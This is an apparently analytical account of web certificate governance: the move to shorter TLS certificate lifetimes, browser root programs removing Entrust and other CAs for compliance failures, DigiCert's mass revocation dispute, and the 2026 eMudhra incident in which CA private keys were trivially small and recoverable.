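In February 2020, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Clint Wilson of Apple announced that Apple would enforce the rejected limit through its own root program. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) give the reason as "the need to protect their users". From 1 September, Apple's software would refuse any new certificate valid for more than 398 days. It would still accept older certificates until they expired, and the rule did not cover private CAs that a company or user had added. Google's representative supported the move at the meeting.

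Apple's rule applied only to its own products, but few websites would buy a certificate that failed on iPhones. CAs were less sure what would happen if they issued one. Apple's public notice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*, set the limit without mentioning penalties. A member who answered the Forum's public enquiries drafted a reply saying there would be none. Others corrected the draft because Apple could punish a violation with measures as severe as distrust, according to *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*. In May, Doug Beattie of the CA GlobalSign was still asking Apple to put the rule in its published policy, and Santoni (2020) endorsed his message in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*.

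Mozilla (2020) found that by July, every CA in its program planned to comply. Google was also preparing Chrome to reject longer certificates, according to TechBeacon's *Google, Apple, Mozilla enforce 1-year max certificate expiration*. That month the Forum voted on a set of rules that root programs had already adopted or planned to adopt, including the 398-day limit. The ballot passed by 15 CAs to four, with one abstention, and no browser maker opposed it (the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020)). Of the 20 CAs that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote.

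The CAs could still benefit from the vote, because one common text is easier to follow and audit than several vendors' separate rules. Cisco, a networking company that votes with the browser makers, supported the limit but abstained. Purvis (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, explained that Cisco was worried about the precedent of adopting rules the Forum had already rejected.

### The vote for 47 days

Apple proposed the next reduction in January 2025, with endorsements from Google, Mozilla and Sectigo. In April, 25 CAs voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the date of each step, and The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029* estimates how often owners will have to renew their certificates.

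| From | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

The limit on how long a CA may reuse a domain check will also fall, from 398 days before the first step to 10 days in March 2029.

At least six CAs that had opposed a 13-month limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the 47-day limit. Entrust abstained. The CAs had almost four years to prepare for the last step, and many already made money from short certificates by selling yearly subscriptions and renewal software. They had also learned in 2020 that browser makers might go ahead despite a no vote. It is unclear from the votes alone which of these reasons mattered most.

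The first step caused no sudden disruption in March 2026 because it applied only to new certificates. SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates four days early and left its customers' yearly billing unchanged, according to an update to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Let's Encrypt's customers had little to adjust to because its certificates already lasted at most 90 days. Let's Encrypt issues most domain-validated certificates, according to *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024).

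The first 200-day certificates expired around 1 October, and the last 398-day ones will expire in April 2027. Many owners who renew by hand have not yet had to do so on the new schedule, so it is too early to tell whether the change has caused more outages.

In July 2026 the CA/Browser Forum adjusted its rules for Extended Validation certificates to match. *Ballot SC102* (2026) passed by 19 CAs to none, and Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers to vote.

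### Why expiry helps when revocation fails

Revocation protects users only if someone notices the problem, the CA revokes the certificate, and the browser receives that information. A browser needs only the certificate and a clock to enforce an expiry date, so the 2025 ballot treats short lifetimes as protection that still works when revocation fails.

If a thief copies a bank's private key on the day its new certificate takes effect, and no revocation reaches customers' browsers, he can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires. Cutting the certificate's lifetime from 398 days to 47 shortens that period by 88%. If he steals the key at a random point in the certificate's life, the average exposure falls from 199 days to about 24.

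This assumes that the bank creates a new key each time it renews and that the thief can no longer get into its server. If the bank keeps the same key, the thief can use the new certificate, which the bank's server sends to every visitor.

Short lifetimes also limit the damage from an outdated or faulty domain check. In 2019 a CA could rely on a check for 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. Just before the March 2026 reduction the maximum was 796 days (398 + 398), and from March 2029 it will be 57 days (10 + 47). This matters when a domain changes hands, because the previous owner may still have a valid certificate for it.

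Shorter lifetimes help much less against a fast attacker, such as the KLAYswap thieves, who needed only two hours. Under a 47-day limit, the false Google certificate that DigiNotar's intruder made on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, more than three weeks after the mass interception began and three days before it ended.

Short lifetimes also make it easier for root programs to remove a CA. Once a browser stops accepting a CA's new certificates, the old ones will expire within 47 days instead of 398. Under a 47-day limit, Symantec's oldest certificates, which Google most wanted to reject, would have expired long before the negotiations began. Certificates that use an ageing algorithm would disappear just as quickly once browsers stopped accepting new ones, and a CA could use backdating to evade a ban for only a few weeks.

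### Cost, outages and devices that cannot renew

How much work this adds depends mostly on whether a certificate owner automates renewal. Suppose a company has 500 certificates and replacing one by hand takes an hour. Renewing each certificate once a year takes 500 hours, while renewing each eight times takes 4,000, about the work of two full-time employees. With automation, the extra renewals take almost no work once the system is running. The SSL Store, which sells certificates, says customers can still buy a year or more of coverage and replace the certificate as often as necessary during that time.

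More renewals also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* warns of systems that obtain a new certificate but never install it, so the site fails when the old one expires. Supporters of the 2019 ballot had argued that long lifetimes cause outages too, because owners forget when or how to renew. Both arguments seem right, since frequent renewal is likely to expose a faulty automated system early but gives people who renew by hand more dates to miss.

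Bailey pointed out that some devices cannot renew certificates automatically. The limits cover only publicly trusted certificates for servers on the internet, so a factory or a bank could move its machines to a private CA. This works if the owner controls both the device and everything that connects to it, but not if members of the public connect with their own browsers, which do not trust the private CA.

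The best reply to these objections is that owners should already be able to replace a certificate within a day. The Baseline Requirements have always obliged CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, and in 2018 Trustico's customers had to replace about 23,000 certificates that quickly. According to the 2025 ballot, many owners never prepared for this. The new schedule usefully forces them to prepare, but they pay for most of the work.

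Automation also makes sites more dependent on their CA. If a site's software renews its 47-day certificate two weeks before expiry, a CA outage longer than two weeks can take the site down unless the owner has arranged a second CA. Critics cited by TechBeacon expected shorter lifetimes to drive customers towards free services such as Let's Encrypt. If that happens, a failure at Let's Encrypt, already the largest CA, will affect even more of the web.

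### What kind of body the Forum is

In October 2019, a month after CAs rejected the 13-month limit, members argued in a mailing list thread called *The purpose of the CA/B Forum*. Sleevi, who represented Google, saw the Forum as a place where browser makers could hear what CAs thought of their requirements and avoid setting conflicting ones. If members did not want to discuss root programs' requirements, he wrote, "there's no point in continuing the Forum itself".

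Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA, the Forum's chair, disagreed. He saw an industry trying to regulate itself and pointed out that CAs had led the work on Extended Validation and network security rules. He objected to browser makers bringing "guns" into the discussion, by which he meant their root program requirements. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who had helped call the Forum's founding meeting, warned that such threats could break antitrust law. Robin Alden, by then at Sectigo, told Sleevi that common minimum rules could be useful to others besides browser makers.

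There was less disagreement about who has the power. A Sectigo podcast from the same month, *What is the CA/Browser Forum*, said that it lay largely with the root stores, because a CA can follow every Forum rule and still lose its place in them. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, compares control of the root to a sovereign's power to decide whom to include. Grindal and colleagues stress cooperation. They argue that competing browser makers share rules because one bad CA endangers every browser's users, and that by doing so private companies have produced a public good. Serrano, Hadan and Camp studied more than 1,300 instances of CA behaviour and found several CAs whose business models favoured selling certificates over following the rules, which is a good reason not to give CAs a real veto over stricter rules.

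The Forum is best described as a place for negotiation, where CAs can influence the details and timing of a change but can stop it only while the largest browser makers are divided or unwilling to act alone. In 2017, when browser makers disagreed with one another, the Forum adopted a CA's compromise, which stood until September 2020. When the Forum voted down the 13-month limit, the limit still applied to almost everyone within a year.

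## The removal of Entrust in 2024 for compliance failures

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, which had been a CA for more than twenty years and whose customers included JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Google made the decision mainly because of how Entrust had responded to its own errors, most of which were small faults in the contents of certificates. Nobody had shown that anyone had stolen Entrust's keys or used a fraudulent Entrust certificate in an attack.

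### A missing web address

On 4 March 2024 Ryan Dickson, a member of Google's Chrome Root Program writing in a personal capacity, told Entrust that some of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required field containing the web address of the CA's practice statement. Since September 2023 the Baseline Requirements had advised CAs to leave this field out, but the Forum's separate guidelines for Extended Validation certificates still required it. Entrust had followed the advice without checking the guidelines.

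Entrust refused to revoke EV TLS certificates that lacked the cPSuri field and kept issuing more with the same fault. Van Brouwershaven (2024) gave the company's reasons on Mozilla's public bug tracker, in *Entrust: EV TLS Certificate cPSuri missing*. He argued that the field had no value for a typical user, as the Baseline Requirements said, and that replacing the certificates would do more harm than the fault because banks and governments managed most of them by hand. He warned against making CAs spend time on "matters driven solely by principle", and Entrust proposed changing the guidelines rather than revoking the certificates.

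One commenter pointed out that Entrust could satisfy both sets of rules by putting the address back into new certificates. Entrust did so on 18 March, within hours of Dickson posting a list of questions on Chrome's behalf. It then had trouble listing all the faulty certificates. Its first list had 24,246, although an outsider had found at least 25,086 in public data. The total eventually reached 26,668.

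By then people were looking closely at Entrust's other certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) describes these faults:

| Fault | Certificates | Rule broken | Revoked by 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address for the practice statement | 26,668 | Extended Validation guidelines | 55% |
| No Extended Validation policy number | 1,963 (part of the 26,668) | Extended Validation guidelines | Not counted separately |
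| Not marked for use by servers | 1,176 | Baseline Requirements | 26% |
| Did not match misplaced text in the practice statement | 6,008 | Entrust's own practice statement | Entrust refused |

Entrust also missed reporting deadlines. It took about 43 hours to publish a preliminary report on the missing address, when the limit was 24. But it corrected its use of an outdated algorithm, SHA-1, in its revocation responses within three days.

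### Why customers press authorities to miss the deadline

Entrust was required to revoke its faulty certificates within five days. A 2018 CA/Browser Forum ballot introduced this limit, which also covers breaches of a CA's own practice statement. More dangerous faults have a 24-hour limit. Neither limit has an exception for harmless errors.

Entrust should therefore have revoked the 26,668 certificates by about 10 March, but it did not tell customers to replace them until 19 March. In May it still had 8,580 to revoke, almost a third of them JPMorgan Chase's, and it planned to revoke the last on 2 June. Van Brouwershaven wrote that customers could not replace so many by hand, and that some had frozen changes to their systems for Easter or the end of the quarter. Entrust often could not tell whether a customer had finished replacing a certificate, because the same one may be on several servers.

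When a certificate has to be revoked, the customer pays for replacing it and risks an outage, while the site's visitors bear most of the risk if a bad certificate stays in use. The customer also pays the CA, so a CA that grants extensions may keep business that a stricter one would lose. Entrust promised in 2020 to recommend automation to its customers, but in June 2024 Mike Shaver, a regular on Mozilla's mailing list, pointed out that Entrust appeared to charge them extra for it.

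Mozilla's guidance allowed delay in exceptional cases if the CA explained the reasons for each customer's delay. Mozilla explicitly rejected the argument that a fault posed no security risk. Entrust often left out the explanations and at first argued that the missing address was harmless.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

DigiCert, by then one of the largest CAs, came under the same pressure in July 2024 over a more dangerous fault. In one of its domain checks, the applicant creates a DNS record whose name starts with an underscore and a random value, such as _k7f2x.example.com. After DigiCert began rebuilding its software in 2019, one part of the new system left out the underscore. According to *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix* (Rowley, 2024), engineers unknowingly fixed the fault in June 2024. A researcher then asked about the change, and DigiCert spent more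 than three weeks requesting serial numbers and making spot checks before it reviewed the code.

The underscore matters because some services let any customer create names under their own domain, such as alice.example.com. These services reserve names that start with an underscore so that customers cannot use them to pass a CA's check. Without the underscore, a customer could have created k7f2x.example.com and obtained a certificate for example.com, which belongs to the service. DigiCert told the public that the only danger was a random value matching a real name by chance, which is practically impossible. A commenter on Mozilla's tracker corrected this.

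Because the fault affected a domain check, DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. It could not tell which checks had included the underscore, so it decided to revoke all 83,267 certificates that might have the fault. It notified the 6,807 customers who held them at 22:36 UTC on 29 July.

One of them, the health benefits company Alegeus, asked a US federal court for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can grant after hearing only one side. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a week's delay would do little harm. The court granted the order the next day, about three and a half hours before DigiCert's deadline.

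The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a meeting in Tokyo, lists gaps in what the judge heard in the dispute between Alegeus and DigiCert. The judge was not told that the Baseline Requirements oblige customers to accept immediate revocation, had not received all the contract documents, and needed an explanation of the public's interest in prompt revocation. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing DigiCert to revoke its certificates.

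The order protected only Alegeus's certificates, but DigiCert gave everyone until 3 August. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, explains that customers running critical infrastructure had warned of outages. DigiCert tried to separate urgent cases from ordinary ones, but gave up on this because so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances. By the evening of 3 August it had revoked all 83,267 certificates and settled the dispute with Alegeus. Its software would have needed about an hour and a half to revoke them. Jeremy Rowley, who had led the compliance team for several years, took responsibility for the failure and resigned.

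The slides called such court orders "an existential threat". The concern is fair, because the deadlines would mean little if any large customer could get a judge to suspend them. Proposals included requiring CAs to contest the orders and publishing the names of customers who seek them. Since December 2025 the CA/Browser Forum has required every CA to describe its plan for mass revocation, including how it tests the plan. This should make CAs better prepared, but a judge could still suspend the deadlines.

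Dickson suggested that having applicants pass several different domain checks at once could prevent some mass revocations, because a flaw discovered later in one check might not invalidate the certificate.

### Whether Entrust was worth the risk

In the spring of 2024, Mozilla initially said that it was not considering removing Entrust. In a letter to its community in May, it judged the incidents "relatively minor initially" but wrote that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. Mozilla asked Entrust for a detailed report by 7 June, including a comparison with the promises it had made after similar failures in 2020. Entrust had promised then never to decide against revocation and to plan for the 24-hour and five-day limits. In its report of 7 June, it repeated some of those promises.

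Google announced its decision on 27 June. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) cited rule violations (some of them "willful"), incomplete incident reports, broken commitments and a habit of blaming others, over more than six years. Errors alone would hardly have distinguished Entrust from other CAs, since Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents, involving many CAs, between 1 January and 20 May.

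Google's test weighs a CA's value against its risk. The value is best understood as what users would lose if the CA left, which is much less than the importance of the sites it serves. JPMorgan Chase's website matters to millions of people, but the bank could buy its certificates from another CA. The risk, however, extends to every site, so a CA that is easy to replace fails the test if Google loses even a little confidence in how it is run.

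Google publishes no figures or threshold for this test, so a CA cannot predict whether it will pass. DigiCert also missed a deadline, over a more serious fault, but stayed in the root store. Google's representatives said that one late revocation was not enough for action and that DigiCert's customers had faced real difficulties. DigiCert had also revoked three times as many certificates in five days as Entrust did in about three months. Its size may have helped too, because removing it would have disrupted many more websites. Entrust's removal a month earlier probably gave DigiCert another reason to revoke quickly, as Matt Palmer suggested in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

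### A cut-off that the authority cannot backdate alone

Chrome used the timestamps from the public logs to reject Entrust's new certificates while accepting existing ones until they expired. In its public announcement, Google set the cut-off at the end of 11 November 2024, having first chosen 31 October.

Suppose a shop buys an Entrust certificate on 5 November and a Certificate Transparency log stamps it that day. Chrome accepts it until it expires. If Entrust issues another certificate on 20 November and backdates it to 5 November, the log still stamps it 20 November, so Chrome rejects it.

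Entrust would have needed a log operator's help to get around the cut-off. Chrome uses the earliest timestamp, so a backdated timestamp from one log might be enough, but the operator would risk exposure because the certificate would be missing from the log's earlier published records. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* warns that several operators could conspire to hide a certificate altogether, which is why Google also checks whether certificates seen in use appear in the logs.

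Apple and Mozilla followed Google in setting cutoff dates for new Entrust TLS certificates. Apple's cutoff was 15 November, according to its *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates*, and Apple also stopped accepting new Entrust certificates for email. Mozilla's cutoff was 30 November, as Ben Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*. Wilson wrote that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had broken.

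Firefox did not yet require logging, so Mozilla had to rely on the date that Entrust wrote in each certificate. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) thought this gave almost no protection because Entrust could backdate a certificate and not log it. He thought Firefox should instead reject any Entrust certificate that expired after 2 January 2026, 398 days after the cut-off. That rule would have had the same practical effect and been harder to misunderstand.

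Ayer also found that much other software copied Mozilla's root list without its cut-off dates. Most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep trusting.

### What became of Entrust's business

Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, said the company was disappointed. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) blamed a misinterpretation of the Forum's rules and called the later errors "non-security related". He also admitted that Entrust had given customers extensions the rules did not allow, and that it could have prevented some of the incidents by keeping its earlier promises.

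Entrust arranged to keep selling certificates, which SSL.com would issue. Entrust would verify the identity of organisations, while SSL.com would check domains and sign and revoke the certificates. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would be responsible for any failure. The division of work was sensible, although a flaw in SSL.com's domain checks came to light the next spring.

The arrangement did not last long. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Sectigo (2025) said the purchase doubled its business with large companies. Entrust completed the handover in September. Entrust's customers, like Symantec's before them, ended up with a large competitor.

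### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google applied the same test to two smaller CAs in 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. On 30 May, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) announced that Chrome would reject their certificates if first logged after 31 July. Google warned that it could remove the CAs sooner or restrict them to certain domain names if either broke Chrome's policy in the meantime.

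Google repeated the grounds it had given for Entrust almost word for word, citing compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress. But it did not list each CA's failures, although Dickson had listed Entrust's, and it gave customers two months instead of more than four. The change also covered certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. Publicly explaining what each CA had done would have been fairer to them and more useful to other CAs.

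Apple had already stopped accepting new certificates from both Netlock and Entrust on the same day in November 2024. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) welcomed Google's decision as an act of accountability and rejected the defence that a breach had no effect on security, because the rules make no exception for harmless breaches.

### Whether small errors predict large ones

Entrust was right that the missing address endangered nobody, and revoking the certificates was a real burden on its customers. Critics usually reply that a CA that handles small errors badly will also handle serious ones badly.

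Entrust's handling of small errors predicted how it would handle later small errors, but its record includes no stolen key or successful impostor. In 2020 it first decided not to revoke certificates that used the wrong algorithm for their type of key, then changed its mind and promised to do better. It was late again to revoke certificates after putting wrong locations in 322 of them, and again in 2024. *Entrust Considered Harmful Part 1* describes the missing address as seeming at first like "another silly mistake", until a compilation of the company's past incidents revealed a much worse pattern. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, also traced the company's problems back to 2020.

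Only a few cases suggest that small errors predict large ones. Comodo left a gap in its partners' checks after a failure in 2008, and an attacker used a similar gap in 2011. Symantec's search for test certificates in 2015 was incomplete, and it was later found unable to vouch for about 30,000 other certificates. But people remember the CAs that went on to fail. DigiNotar's audits had also given no such warning. Testing the idea would require comparing how often CAs with good and bad records later had disasters, and there have been too few disasters to do that. Removing a CA also makes it impossible to learn whether it would have gone on to have one.

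DigiCert's missing underscore is a better argument for enforcing the rules strictly. Even an experienced CA described a dangerous fault as practically harmless, so root programs have good reason not to let CAs decide which breaches matter.

The case also shows why customers need to be able to replace certificates quickly. During the dispute over the missing address, a commenter asked Entrust whether it could have met the 24-hour limit if 24,000 keys had leaked. Entrust later said it was technically able to revoke on time. That is plausible, since DigiCert was too, but DigiCert still took five days because so many of its customers were not ready.

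## eMudhra's guessable signing keys in 2026

On 17 October 2026, a researcher showed browser makers that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA that sells certificates under the name emSign. One of the keys was the number 4. Six of these intermediates could issue certificates for any website, and two could certify software publishers. This error was far more dangerous than the ones that lost Entrust its place in the root stores two years earlier, which endangered nobody.

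In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno Böck (2026) calls the eMudhra case the first full compromise of private keys that could issue trusted website certificates. In the earlier DigiNotar breach, the intruder used the company's keys without needing to copy them.

### How to find a private key of 4

The eight keys were of a type based on elliptic curves. For this purpose, a curve is a large set of points, each a pair of whole numbers, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone who uses the curve starts from the same point, G. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key printed in the certificate is the point Q that results from adding up d copies of G:

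Q = d × G

On P-384, the curve eMudhra used, the private key d should be a random 384-bit number, about 116 digits long. A computer can calculate the public key Q from d almost instantly, but there is no known practical way to calculate a d of that size from Q.

A toy curve shows the arithmetic. Take the points that satisfy y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, and let G be (5, 1). The first four multiples are:

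- 1 × G = (5, 1)
- 2 × G = (6, 3)
- 3 × G = (10, 6)
- 4 × G = (3, 1)

If a CA picks 4 as its private key, its certificate contains the public key (3, 1). An attacker starts with G, keeps adding G, and compares each result with that public key. The fourth result matches, so the attacker knows the private key is 4 and can sign whatever the CA can sign.

On the toy curve he would soon find any key, because there are only 18 to try. P-384 has about 4 × 10^115, far too many to search, but he can still try the first few hundred in no time. eMudhra's keys each took up 48 bytes, and every byte except the last was zero, so none could be larger than 255. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second:

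| Pair of intermediates | Use | Private key of the G3B version | Private key of the G3C version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM DV TLS CA | Websites | 156 | 230 |
| EM OV TLS CA | Websites | 155 | 4 |
| EM EV TLS CA | Websites | 115 | 56 |
| EM OV CS CA | Code signing | 66 | 237 |

Chance cannot explain keys this small, because a properly random key has about a 1 in 10^113 chance of falling below 256. The certificates still passed every format check because 4 × G, the public key for a private key of 4, is a valid point on the curve.

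### Two keys under one label

CAs create their most important keys in a key ceremony, in which staff follow a prepared script. eMudhra held the ceremony for these keys on 30 April 2025 and generated them inside a hardware security module. It has since given two accounts of what went wrong, and *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes both.

eMudhra gave the first account on Mozilla's bug tracker. It wrote that the module had created good keys, as intended. But eMudhra wanted copies in its American and European data centres, for customers whose data had to stay in those regions. Staff had therefore approved a change to the usual script so that they could rehearse the export, which meant encrypting each key ("wrapping" it) and decrypting it again. A flaw in the code then caused the module to create a second, weaker set of keys. Because the labels were similar, staff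 used the weak keys by mistake when they requested certificates from eMudhra's root.

The second account, in a written answer to Google, differs slightly. The script wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it again, which left two keys in the module under the same label. The staff knew there were two but did not realise they contained different data, and eMudhra issued the certificates for the imported keys.

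The module either generated the weak keys or received them back damaged after a round trip that should not have changed them. The second explanation fits the numbers better. A module that had just produced good keys is unlikely to have then generated eight in a row with 47 zero bytes, but a script that kept one byte of each key and filled the rest with zeros would produce exactly that. This is only an inference, because neither account identifies the faulty line of code.

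The security module stops people from copying a key, but guarding the keys more closely could not have prevented this mistake, because people could calculate the key from a public certificate. Hochstein notes the irony that a customer requirement meant to improve security and a rehearsal meant to make the export safer both contributed to the failure.

### The warning of June 2025

eMudhra had a chance to find the weak keys within weeks. An intermediate CA signs its own revocation list, and software checks that signature against the key in the intermediate's certificate. On 29 May 2025, eMudhra published the first lists for the six website intermediates, and all six signatures failed the check. It now says that it had signed them with the good keys, according to shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*. The certificates contained the weak ones.

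Sectigo, which had cross-signed the intermediates earlier that month, noticed the problem and emailed eMudhra on 3 June. A filter quarantined the message, and Sectigo wrote again two days later. On the morning of 6 June, eMudhra's technical staff took about three hours to trace the fault and publish new lists. They signed these with the weak keys, so the signatures matched and the error disappeared.

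eMudhra's report on the public tracker, *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* (2025), blamed a manual process that had used the wrong key configuration. The company promised to automate the process and to check each signature before publication. Mozilla closed the case that summer.

The new check could not have exposed the flaw, because a signature made with the key 4 is mathematically valid. To find the flaw, somebody needed to ask why the module held two different keys for each intermediate. Only eMudhra could inspect the module, but others following the case could have asked that question, and they had good reason to because the report used the vague phrase "incorrect CA key configuration".

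### What auditors and researchers missed

Under the yearly audit rule, an audit covering the day of the ceremony should have been complete before October 2026. An auditor who relied on the records could have correctly found an approved script, an approved change to it and keys stored in a proper security module. The CA's own quarterly checks were no more likely to reveal the problem, since they sample issued certificates, and eMudhra says these intermediates had issued none to customers.

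A direct technical test would have been more useful than a review of records, as it would have been at DigiNotar. Testing eMudhra's keys takes less than a second and requires no access to the company.

Böck came close to running that test. He develops badkeys, a program that looks for insecure public keys, and regularly runs it on every CA certificate in the vendors' shared database. In November 2025 Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys also look for small elliptic-curve keys. Böck already had a script that generated the first 16 multiples for common curves. If he had added them to the blocklist, badkeys would have found the key 4.

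Böck held off on adding the check because he wanted a method that could cover many more values without an enormous list. One candidate, baby-step giant-step, needs only about 2√N steps to find any key up to N. To find eMudhra's key 230, for example, the program would store the multiples from 1 × G to 16 × G, subtract 16 × G from the public key 14 times, and find the remainder, 6 × G, in its list. With a list of a million multiples, it could find any key up to a trillion. But Böck was busy with a different flaw, in RSA keys, and had not added the check when the news broke.

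Many people have since searched for similar keys, and by 3 December Böck knew of no others in real use. Root programs could run this test on every key that a CA discloses. It would catch only this type of weak key, but it takes almost no effort.

### Three days in October

The researcher, who called himself Wayne, proved he had the eight keys by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of them. Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026) gives an hourly timeline, and Jackson confirms the times for Mozilla in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

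| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Google receives the report |
| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome blocks the six website keys |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| 18 October, 09:38 | eMudhra has revoked all eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them on its devices, and Sectigo revokes its cross-signatures |
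| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, Mozilla removes eMudhra's root from its shared list, and the public learns of the flaw |

Chrome and Firefox each blocked the certificates within three hours of the report, because their blocklists update in the background. eMudhra revoked the certificates well within the seven days that the Baseline Requirements allow for an intermediate.

Browser makers kept the flaw secret until 20 October, though they privately warned the makers of other software on the 19th. Secrecy was easier to justify than in the Comodo case, because anyone who learned of the flaw could have calculated the keys. But it was also hard to maintain, and on the 19th Böck heard rumours, saw eMudhra's keys on Chrome's public blocklist and worked out the rest, much as Jacob Appelbaum had done with Comodo in 2011.

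### Why other software stayed exposed

Many programs besides browsers make secure connections, including the download tool curl and programs written in languages such as Python or Go. Helme explains that most of them trust any certificate that leads to a root on a list stored on the machine. By default they don't check whether a certificate has been revoked or appears in the public logs, so eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations did not protect them.

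Generator Labs demonstrated this with a test site that used one of the compromised intermediates. curl and Python on a standard Enterprise Linux 9 machine connected to the site without errors three days after Chrome and Firefox had begun rejecting it.

Repairs were slow because there are many separate lists of trusted roots. One Python program may use the operating system's roots while another on the same machine uses a package called certifi, so the owner has to update both. Go's developers put their fix in the language's own code, so owners must rebuild their existing programs to get it. A container, which packages a program with the files it needs, keeps its old root list until somebody rebuilds the container.

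Debian, Ubuntu and several other Linux distributions had released fixes by 20 October. A site set up to publicise the flaw, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), later listed fixed versions of Fedora and Node.js, while FreeBSD's was still pending. Apple had protected its devices on 19 October, but the copies of curl and git that come with macOS still needed a fix. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) found no fix for them on 2 November. Apple released one on 9 November, more than three weeks after Wayne's report, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

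These programs are attractive targets because many installers and devices download new software over a secure connection and run it without checking a separate signature. An attacker who could intercept such a download and present a forged certificate could run their own code on the machine. Helme also warns about the servers that companies use to build software, which often hold passwords to other systems.

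Sectigo's cross-signatures made the repair harder. In May 2025 it had signed a second certificate for each of the eight keys, so a website certificate forged with the key 4 had two routes to trust:

1. Forged certificate, eMudhra's intermediate, eMudhra's root (emSign ECC Root CA - G3).
2. Forged certificate, Sectigo's certificate for the same intermediate, Sectigo's root (AAA Certificate Services).

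Removing eMudhra's root did not protect software that also trusted Sectigo's. The temporary remedy for Enterprise Linux therefore blocked both roots, even though Sectigo's own keys were sound. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome avoided this problem by blocking the keys themselves, which covered every certificate that contained them.

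Sectigo could have tested the keys before signing them. It deserves some credit for reporting the faulty revocation lists, but its signatures had already given eMudhra's guessable keys a second path to a trusted root.

### What the public logs can and cannot show

Anyone who looked at the certificates in the 17 months before Wayne's report could have calculated the keys. Google found no website certificate from the six intermediates in the Certificate Transparency logs before it blocked them. Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox now all reject unlogged certificates, so Google's finding is strong evidence that nobody used the keys to deceive their users.

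The website logs cannot show whether anyone attacked curl or Python, which would have accepted a forged certificate that no log contained. Curl and Python also do not normally send revocation queries, so an attack on them would not have left the kind of record that revealed the scale of the interception in Iran in 2011. Browser makers' logging rules do not cover code-signing certificates, so an attacker could also have used those two keys to make malware look legitimate without appearing in the website logs.

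*eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October. This is mildly reassuring because widespread misuse would probably have been noticed, though a few careful attacks on servers might not have been.

### The exit from the business

The repair disrupted eMudhra's legitimate customers. Programs that cannot block an intermediate had to drop the whole root, along with every genuine certificate under it. eMudhra first estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

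Some of those customers were public bodies, as in the Netherlands in 2011. Users complained to Mozilla that they could not load two Indian government sites, tec.gov.in and udyamregistration.gov.in. Mozilla linked both complaints to its main report on the case, *eMudhra: Private key compromise of Intermediate Certificates* (2026).

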